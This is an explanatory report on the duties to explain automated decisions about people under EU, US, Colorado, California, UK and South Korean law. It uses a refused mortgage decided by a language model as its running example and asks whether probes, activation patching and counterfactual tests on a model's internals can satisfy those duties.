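# Transparency and accountability duties for automated decisions, and whether tracing a model's internals can meet them

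## Automated decisions, the parties involved and what is inside a model

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or materially influences. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, landlords to screen tenants and public agencies to award benefits. FinRegLab (2023) reports that machine-learning models determine the outcome of credit applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week.

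Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require the organisations behind these systems to explain decisions, document how the systems work and submit them to checks. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models, offers an unusual kind of evidence for these tasks. A researcher can change numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer and see whether the answer changes. Whether such evidence can satisfy the legal duties depends on who needs to know what, and on what can be observed inside a model.

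### One refused loan

Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for a mortgage. The bank's software puts her income, the loan amount, her debts relative to her income and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house into a written template. It sends the text to a language model, a program trained to continue text. The model returns the word "deny" and, on a second line, a list of code numbers for the reasons. The bank refuses the loan and writes to tell her.

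*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this arrangement to study mortgage underwriting, with nine standard reason codes for the model to choose from. Real lenders are moving the same way. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms have begun to use language-model agents alongside human loan officers. *Hidden in the Reasons* also cites figures under which 38% of lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on third-party products.

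The refusal involves the nurse, the bank and two developers. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people. A developer builds or supplies the model or system. Here, one company sells the underwriting software and another trained the language model inside it.

| Party | What it can see | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own application and the bank's letter | Why the bank refused, whether it had its facts right, what would change the result |
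| Bank (deployer) | The application, the output, its own lending policy, the supplier's manual | Whether the output is sound enough to act on, and which reasons it can truthfully give |
| Underwriting-software company (developer of the decision system) | The template, the settings, perhaps logs of inputs and outputs | How the language model behaves on loan applications, and when an update alters that |
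| Language-model company (developer of the model) | Training data and everything inside the model, but often little of what customers do with it | Which decisions its customers use the model for, and what failures they find |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whether the bank and its suppliers followed the rules, for all applicants |
| Auditor | Whatever a contract or the law opens up | Enough to check the companies' claims without taking their word |

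The bank has to give the nurse reasons but may see nothing of the model's workings, and the company that can see them may not know that the nurse exists. This mismatch is older than language models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, wants managers to understand their scoring models thoroughly, but it also acknowledges that the details of credit-bureau scores are mostly confidential. Both statements are in its manual chapter *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), in text that dates from 2007.

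A gap of this kind can mislead even a careful deployer. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) maps a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat. Software scores most candidates and human evaluators score the rest, but the ranked list that reaches the recruiter doesn't show whether software or a person scored each candidate. Human evaluators let earlier answers influence how they score later ones, while the software scores each answer independently. A recruiter comparing two identical scores could therefore misunderstand one of them.

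Brännström and colleagues distinguish between knowing how a system is built and having access to the values from an actual case. Even with the complete manual for its underwriting software, the bank may be unable to reconstruct the decision to refuse the nurse unless someone kept the exact text sent to the model, the model's version and its reply.

Accountability means having to answer for the outcome. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) defines it as reporting, explaining or justifying algorithmic decisions, and dealing with the harm they do. It is harder to say who is accountable. According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), one can hold the designers responsible because they should have foreseen the failure, or the organisation that chose to use the system. But if the system learns from data,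 the designers can reply that nobody could have predicted the particular decision. Writers on the subject call the result a responsibility gap.

Supply chains widen it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three possibilities: a supplier may keep its knowledge of a risk confidential, it may not know that it created one, or the risk may arise only when separate products are combined. The nurse's case could easily be of the third kind. The template in *Hidden in the Reasons* includes the share of minority residents in the applicant's neighbourhood. A language model might have learned to associate such neighbourhoods with default, and a software company might have included the field for some innocent purpose, though neither would do harm alone. In hiring, the chain also includes data vendors and platform companies, and *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement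 and Accountability Attribution* (2026) argues that bias then becomes hard to measure and hard to attribute to anyone.

In practice, the deployer tends to be held responsible first. An interviewee in Mortgage Professional America's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* says a mortgage broker is "on the hook" for what an underwriting tool bought from a supplier does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would leave primary responsibility with the deployer, but would have regulators also look at what the suppliers contributed.

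### What people mean by transparency

The nurse, the regulator and the auditor may all ask for transparency but want different things. The nurse wants to know why the bank refused her, so she needs an explanation of that one decision in words she can act on. The regulator and the bank, as the software company's customer, want documentation of what the system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs and where it fails. The auditor wants to run cases through the system or examine the inside of the model, without relying on anyone's description.

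*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) separates the information that developers give deployers from the explanations that affected people receive. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) instead separates features that people see while using a system, such as plain-language explanations and confidence indicators, from features of its governance, which include independent audits, training-data information and privacy policies. When weighing evidence, it is better to keep audits separate from the company's documents, because those are its own account of itself.

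Achieving one of these does little to achieve the others. The bank could truthfully tell the nurse that her debts were too high for her income, but she would not learn whether people with the same debts in other neighbourhoods got their loans. Sixty pages of documentation would not explain why the bank refused her. An outsider who tested ten thousand invented applications might find discrimination but still not know whether it decided her case.

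Brännström and colleagues propose one criterion for all of this: a system is transparent to a person to the degree that its structure can settle that person's legitimate questions. An explanation of something the system cannot settle is at best an approximation, however well written. The criterion sets a minimum, because they deliberately leave aside whether the nurse would understand the answer.

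*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should test AI systems, rather than rely on companies to publish more, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that check their own work. The paper covers the safety and security of the most capable models, but its terms also apply to lending. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

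*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) sets stricter conditions for an audit. The auditor must be independent, must work systematically to a standard or certification, and must evaluate the whole system and its risks. If a model's developer runs an experiment on the model's internals, the result is therefore an evaluation that an auditor may use, not an audit. The experiment also covers only the language model, and leaves out the template, the bank's lending policy and any loan officer with the power to overrule the output. But Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model.

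People use "audit" and "assurance" differently, so contracts should define them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the company's processes.

### From application to decision

The bank could have used a simpler model, and many lenders do. To build a credit scorecard, a statistician takes records of past loans and cuts each characteristic into bands. Credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person is using, might have a band for everything above 80%. Each band gets a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more common the band is among borrowers who defaulted than among those who repaid. If 30% of defaulters fell in the top band against 10% of the others, its weight is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.10. A logistic regression then estimates how much each characteristic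 should count alongside the rest:

log-odds of default = a + b₁W₁ + b₂W₂ + …

where each W is the applicant's weight of evidence on one characteristic and each b is a fitted coefficient. The last step converts the result into points. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the usual scale, on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If 20 points double the odds and the coefficient is 1, the top utilisation band costs an applicant 1.10 × 20/ln 2, or about 32 points, compared with a band of zero weight. The lender adds up the points and refuses applicants below its cut-off.

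Anyone with the scorecard can see where an applicant lost points, but the scorecard weighs each factor without regard to the rest of the file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) points out that credit utilisation of 85% gets the same weight in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent arrears.

Boosted-tree models relax this. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is utilisation above 60%? did the applicant miss a payment last year?) that ends in a number. The training procedure fits one small tree, then adds more, often hundreds, each fitted to correct the errors left by those before it. The model adds up their numbers to estimate the log-odds of default, and the lender refuses the application if the estimate is above a cut-off. Because a question about utilisation can depend on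 the answer to one about missed payments, the same utilisation may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another.

The textbook chapter *Ensembles* calls a single decision tree "a policy you can read" and a thousand averaged together something you cannot. Experian's *Machine Learning for Real-World Credit Risk* (2018), a credit bureau's blog post, argues that statisticians can explain the logic of such a model because it consists of decision trees. The textbook's description is more accurate for an auditor, who can follow the nurse's application through every tree and reproduce her score exactly, but cannot give a thousand small additions as a reason in a letter. To say which fact lowered her score most, the analyst also has to choose other applicants to compare her with.

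A language model has no bands or points, and its developer probably did not build it for lending. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describe the same route from text to output:

1. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers.
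2. The lists pass through a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.
3. Within a layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the debt figure near the start of the application can affect the numbers at its end. A second block, the feed-forward network, then processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the running list.
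4. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final token into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary.
5. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the software picks the next token.

Suppose the nurse's text ends with "Decision:" and the logits are 15.1 for "deny" and 14.2 for "approve". The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 0.9. Since e^0.9 is about 2.5, "deny" is about two and a half times as probable as "approve". If the software always takes the most probable token, as Agarwal and colleagues had it do, the output is "deny". A gap of 0.1 would have produced the same word, so the bank cannot tell a close decision from a clear one by reading the answer. The model then generates the reason codes in the same way, token by token, with "deny" already in the text. This procedure does not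 guarantee that the codes correspond to whatever made "deny" more probable.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they are the same for every applicant. An activation is the list of numbers that one part of the model produces while processing a given input, so the nurse's application has its own activations. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. A component is any part of the model that one can study separately, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron.

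Douglas (2025) argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* that language models are too complex for anyone to trace the path from input to output. Douglas also argues that the usual substitutes, which estimate each input's influence without looking inside the model, only approximate that path. The point about the substitutes is fair, but whoever holds the weights can record every activation when the model processes the nurse's application. Tracing is difficult because there are so many activations. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, a 300-token application produces about 39 million numbers at the layer outputs alone, none of them labelled.

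### Watching an activation and changing it

An analyst can interpret those numbers by looking for a direction, a pattern across an activation's numbers that tracks a concept. For example, the analyst might record the activations at layer 20 for five thousand applications and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether each applicant lives in a mostly minority neighbourhood. Suppose the probe is nearly always right, and the applications it scores highest are also refused most often.

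The analyst now knows that layer 20 contains information about the neighbourhood and that this information is correlated with refusal, but not whether the model used it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only as a source of hypotheses. Similarly, a photograph in a paper loan file shows that the loan officer could have known the applicant's race, but not whether it affected the decision.

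To find out, the analyst has to intervene by running the nurse's application again, overwriting the activation at layer 20, letting the remaining layers finish and reading the logits. If "deny" led by 0.9 before and "approve" leads by 0.4 now, with everything else the same, the overwritten numbers affected this decision. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such a "causal lever" from a "passive correlate". Causal tracing, also called activation patching, is an intervention of this type in which the replacement numbers come from the model's run on another input. If the logits don't change, the analyst learns less, because another component may supply the same information.

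These experiments require access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run them. A bank that has neither can still submit the same application twice, changing only the neighbourhood. Two inputs that differ in a single fact are called a counterfactual pair, and a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs is called a behavioural test. This test also provides causal evidence, because if the answer changes, the neighbourhood made the difference. However, the bank will not know which components of the model carried the effect.

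## Establishing what must be explained to the person affected

The explanation the bank must give the nurse after refusing her loan depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the software made. In Vienna, the bank must explain the automated procedure if she asks. In Denver, it must write to her even if she doesn't ask, and from January 2027 it must also tell her what part the software played. If a loan officer has properly considered her file, only some of these rights apply.

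### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

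Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires the controller to give the person affected, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Article 12 allows one month for the reply, and two more if the request is complex.

The word "solely" left a gap, because a credit agency could say that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that a member of its staff had signed the refusal. The bank also would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. It disclosed the score and its general method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. The Court held that an agency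 makes an automated decision when it calculates someone's probability of repaying, if the lender "draws strongly" on that figure in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

An auditor applying *SCHUFA* needs the bank's records of how often its staff depart from the language model's output. If loan officers overrule the model in two files out of a thousand, their signatures are unlikely to take the refusals outside Article 22, though the Court did not set a percentage threshold.

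The ruling also affects who owes the nurse an explanation. SCHUFA sold its own scores and was responsible for them. A software company that processes applications only on the bank's instructions would normally count as the bank's processor rather than a controller, so the bank would owe the explanation.

### A refused phone contract at ten euros a month

*SCHUFA* left open what an explanation has to contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a case pending before an administrative court in Vienna.

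A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness too low. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 a federal court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score was produced. There were also signs that the agency's account was untrue, since the score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the operator had refused her for poor creditworthiness.

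The Vienna court had to work out what the agency still owed her, and it appointed an expert, who wanted four things disclosed:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's account against other cases.

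With all this, a competent person could recompute the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different test, based on the purpose of the right. It reasoned that someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it, so Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Lawyers had disputed whether such a right existed, because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, and recitals are not binding on their own. Under this test, the controller must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in reaching the result.

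The Court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose a bank sent the nurse its scorecard equation with every coefficient. She still couldn't tell which band she fell into, where the cut-off lay or which factors led to the refusal. A bank that used a language model could send her billions of weights, and she would learn even less. But the Court held that complexity does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. The nurse must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the controller used them. The press release isn't binding, but a deployer would be wise to explain both.

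The expert's other items are still of some use under this test. A list of CK's data points, showing how each one affected her score, comes close to what the judgment requires, provided that the agency puts it into words.

In paragraph 62, the Court said that for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, if a lender's scorecard deducts 32 points for high credit utilisation and an applicant missed the cut-off by 20, the lender could truthfully write that she would have passed with low utilisation and everything else the same. A behavioural test on the altered application is enough to produce this statement.

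It is less clear whether that statement can suffice on its own. The Court said only that the national court "could" find it clear enough, and the explanation must still describe what the controller actually applied. In CK's case, if the agency had calculated one result for her and another for the phone operator, it had to explain the difference. A statement about how changed data would have affected the "equal weighting" score would have been clear, but it would have described the wrong calculation.

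A lender that uses this method should therefore keep proof that it ran the altered application through the same model version, template and settings that produced the refusal. It should also test more than one change. If either smaller debts or a smaller loan would have reversed the decision, a letter that mentions only the debts gives the nurse an incomplete explanation.

The Vienna court had hoped CK could verify the agency's account herself, but the Court of Justice referred her to the ordinary right of access to check her personal data. If a controller objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

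### The AI Act's right to an explanation

If a loan officer reads every file and regularly overrules the model, the bank's refusals may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would still cover them. Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes systems for scoring people's credit, recruiting staff and assessing eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

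Those main elements can include factors the model never processed. If the loan officer refused the nurse partly because of a doubtful property valuation, an accurate account of the language model would omit the valuation, and the bank would have to add it. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so fully automated refusals remain mainly a GDPR matter.

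Under the Act as originally adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in Chapter III, but this did not change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The proposal's practical effect on Article 86 is less certain, because the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are also in Chapter III. A bank could argue that no system is high-risk until those provisions apply, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A deployer should check the amended text of Article 113, which sets the dates, before relying on the bank's argument.

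### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer took part in the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant that they may ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender must provide the reasons within 30 days.

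Regulation B requires the lender to give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This is much less than the explanation of procedure that CK could demand in Vienna.

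The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a credit scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored. It must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't understand how that factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

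To pick the principal reasons from a scorecard, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off. It may instead use the average among all applicants, or any method with substantially similar results. Invented figures show that the choice can matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
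|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 18 | 50 | 52 |
| Missed payments | 40 | 55 | 76 |
| Length of employment | 22 | 30 | 31 |

Utilisation is the main reason when the applicant is compared with those who barely passed, with a shortfall of 32 points, against 15 for missed payments. Missed payments become the main reason when the comparison is with all applicants, with a shortfall of 36 points, against 34 for utilisation. Both lists of reasons are lawful. A lender that gives several reasons will name the same factors either way, but the factor named by a lender that gives only one will depend on the comparison group, so the audit file should record which group it used.

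A language model assigns no points to factors, so neither calculation is available. A general-purpose model that a bank prompts to approve or deny applications would probably not meet Regulation B's definition of a statistically sound scoring system. The regulation treats every other method as a "judgmental system", for which the reasons must relate to the factors that the decision-maker actually reviewed. Under either classification, the reasons in the letter must be true. A bank that copied the model's reason codes into its letter would be asserting that they were the real reasons, with only the model's own text as evidence.

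The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its own technology is too opaque. It also said that lenders who use methods that explain a model's decisions after the fact must be able to validate the accuracy of those methods, which may be impossible for some models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the sample checklist in Regulation B. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of particular purchases, "purchasing history" would probably be too general.

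The circulars are guidance and create no duties of their own. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, so anyone citing either circular should first check whether the withdrawal notice lists it. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary. An argument based on the regulation and commentary, with the circulars used at most as illustrations, holds even if the Bureau changes or withdraws its guidance.

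### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

Regulation B protects only credit applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), usually cited as SB 26-189, will require explanations in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado statute are largely exempt, as are many health-care bodies.

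The duty applies when a decision is adverse and the system "materially influenced" it. An adverse decision is a refusal, a termination, a material cut, or terms so much worse than other people's that they could effectively shut someone out. A system materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Trivial and clerical uses do not count, nor does a tool that only summarises a file for a human reader.

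Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must tell her how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used, so far as the developer has supplied that information. It must also explain her rights. She can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must not simply defer to the output, and must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output, though the developer need not reveal the model's weights.

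The statute does not require the notice to give principal reasons. That requirement appears in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft that the state Attorney General's office filed in August. As in Regulation B, a reference to internal policies is too vague, whereas "credit score and length of employment" would do. The draft goes further than Regulation B in three respects:

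- If a principal reason was an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it. An employer that rejected someone because it inferred her socioeconomic status from her job history and location would have to say so.
- If the reason was a score, the notice must give the score. In the draft's example, a landlord doubles a deposit and must disclose a property-damage risk score of 82 out of 100.
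- If a fact led to automatic refusal, the notice must name that fact.

Inferences cause the most trouble when a bank has to explain a language model's decision. A scorecard contains only the characteristics that a statistician put there, but a language model may infer something nobody asked it to. The bank would have to discover that inference before it could include it in a letter.

Under the August draft, a deployer must be able to explain how the system influenced the decision and used the person's data, and to explain the principal reasons accurately. If the model were opaque, the bank would therefore be in breach each time it refused an application, unless it could establish the reasons in another way, such as by testing altered applications.

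For most refused loans, the federal notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act will supply much of the required explanation. Colorado's statute accepts that notice if it also meets the state's own requirements. The August draft would accept the federal reasons if the lender adds the information about the system and about the applicant's rights and sends everything within 30 days of the decision. A careful lender would also add a sentence on the system's role, since the statute requires one. Where no federal notice is due, the full Colorado notice applies. The draft gives the example of a bank that sends a card debt to collections because a system inferred from the customer's location, credit score and payment history that she was unlikely to pay.

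### Disputes over the Colorado rules

The Attorney General must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. Lawyers at Seyfarth warned in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the August draft would create more work than the statutes suggest. The Department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) raises the most detailed industry objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce.

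The main dispute is over how to tell whether software influenced a human's decision. Under the October draft, the state presumes material influence if the output concerned the affected person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied hard cut-offs or that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information, or by presenting other evidence from the time of the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption covers a trained loan officer who reaches the same answer as the model on independent grounds, and the more accurate the model, the more often that will happen.

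An officer's agreement with the model doesn't show that the model influenced the decision. But only the deployer has the records that could show the officer decided independently, which is a good reason to make it produce them. A bank could have officers record a provisional decision before they see the model's output, then count how often they change it. An experiment on the model's internals could show what made the model produce "deny", but not whether the officer would have refused the loan without that output.

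Crenshaw also asks the Department to drop two disclosure rules. The first would make deployers name every source of personal data, including the sources their data brokers used. The statute's wording is "types, categories, and sources", and the Chamber argues that categories such as "public records" should be enough. The second would make deployers disclose the final score or ranking when someone requests her personal data. The Chamber fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. One applicant could learn very little from one score, so the risk comes mainly from someone who collects many scores and the inputs behind them.

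Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the rules a positive step but testified that many of them would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The statute also limits what a person can do about a bad notice, because only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, the Attorney General's office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that it considers curable, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

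Technology and banking groups also complained about the short time to prepare and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw reports that the Department has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but notes that this promise does not bind later enforcement decisions.

Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI sued in April 2026. The suit challenged the 2024 law, which SB 26-189 has since replaced, and the new act imposes no duties before January. In *A view from DC*, published on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still treats 1 January as the compliance deadline. Deployers should do the same unless a court orders otherwise.

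### California's access right

California's rules on automated decisions, which are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, take effect on the same day. They apply to fewer organizations than Colorado's but give the people affected more. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover only businesses that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handle personal information on more than 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profits.

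California's rules are also harder to trigger. They apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the nurse's loan officer met all three conditions, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's might. If the officer only clicked "confirm", the decision would meet both states' tests.

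California entitles people to information about an automated decision at two points. Before collecting data for the system, the business must tell them how the system works, which categories of information affect its output and what happens if they opt out. After the decision, they can ask for the system's purpose, how the system processed their information (including its parameters and the specific output), what the business decided and how the business used the output. The business must generally answer within 45 days, which it can extend to 90. It must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some admissions and hiring tools.

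"Parameters" is an awkward word here because engineers use it for a model's weights. An applicant would learn nothing from a list of weights, and a business would do better to describe the factors that shaped the model's output in her case and how they counted. The question will seldom arise for mortgages, because the California act exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of a loan file. The new access right will matter more to job applicants and tenants.

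### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. They define a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may now make such decisions more freely, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell people about significant decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow it.

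In South Korea, the Personal Information Protection Act lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and in some cases refuse the decision or have a human review it. The organisation has 30 days to respond and can extend this for good reason. A separate credit information statute gives borrowers similar rights. Since January 2026, the country's AI Basic Act has also required businesses that offer high-impact AI, including systems for loan screening and hiring, to plan how they will explain results and the main criteria behind them, as far as is technically possible. A Korean lender with an opaque model can invoke that qualification, but an Austrian lender cannot, because the Court of Justice held that complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining its decision.

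### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Request about a solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in intelligible form | One month, extendable by two | Controller, which may be the credit agency |
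| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Request about a decision based on a listed high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Deployer |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, with or without software | Specific principal reasons, true to the factors actually considered or scored | 30 days from a completed application | Lender |
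| Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | The decision and the system's role, access to details of system and data, rights; under the August draft rules, also principal reasons | 30 days from the decision | Deployer |
| California privacy regulations, from 1 January 2027 | Request about a significant decision made without human involvement | Purpose, how the system processed the data, output, outcome and use | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Business above the thresholds |
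| UK data-protection law | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; on request, meaningful information about the logic | One month for requests, extendable by two | Controller |
| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act | Request about a fully automated decision with significant effects | Explanation of the decision | 30 days, extendable | Organisation handling the data |

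## Establishing what developers must document and hand over

Developers mostly have to provide documents and test results. A company that sells underwriting software in Europe will have to describe how it built the system, equip it to keep logs, measure its accuracy and tell the bank how to read its output. The company that trained the language model inside the software has to provide a shorter description. A lawyer could argue that some phrases in these rules cover model internals, but the main European rules do not apply until December 2027, so courts have not had a chance to test that argument.

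### The technical file behind a high-risk system

The AI Act calls a developer a "provider" and places most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. In the nurse's case, the provider is the underwriting-software company, and its system is high-risk because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, justifies the rules partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Articles 11 to 15 do not expressly require the developer to find out why its system made a decision.

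Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before it sells the system, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must allow the authorities to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists the contents, which for underwriting software would include:

- the system's purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones;
- any pre-trained model from another company, and how the developer integrated or modified it;
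- the training data, its origin, and how the developer selected and cleaned it;
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- tests of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, with logs and with reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- accuracy for particular groups of people, and foreseeable sources of discrimination.

The bank has no general right to see this file. Developers of credit and hiring systems also assess their own compliance without an outside body, so the first outsider to read the file may be an official investigating a complaint.

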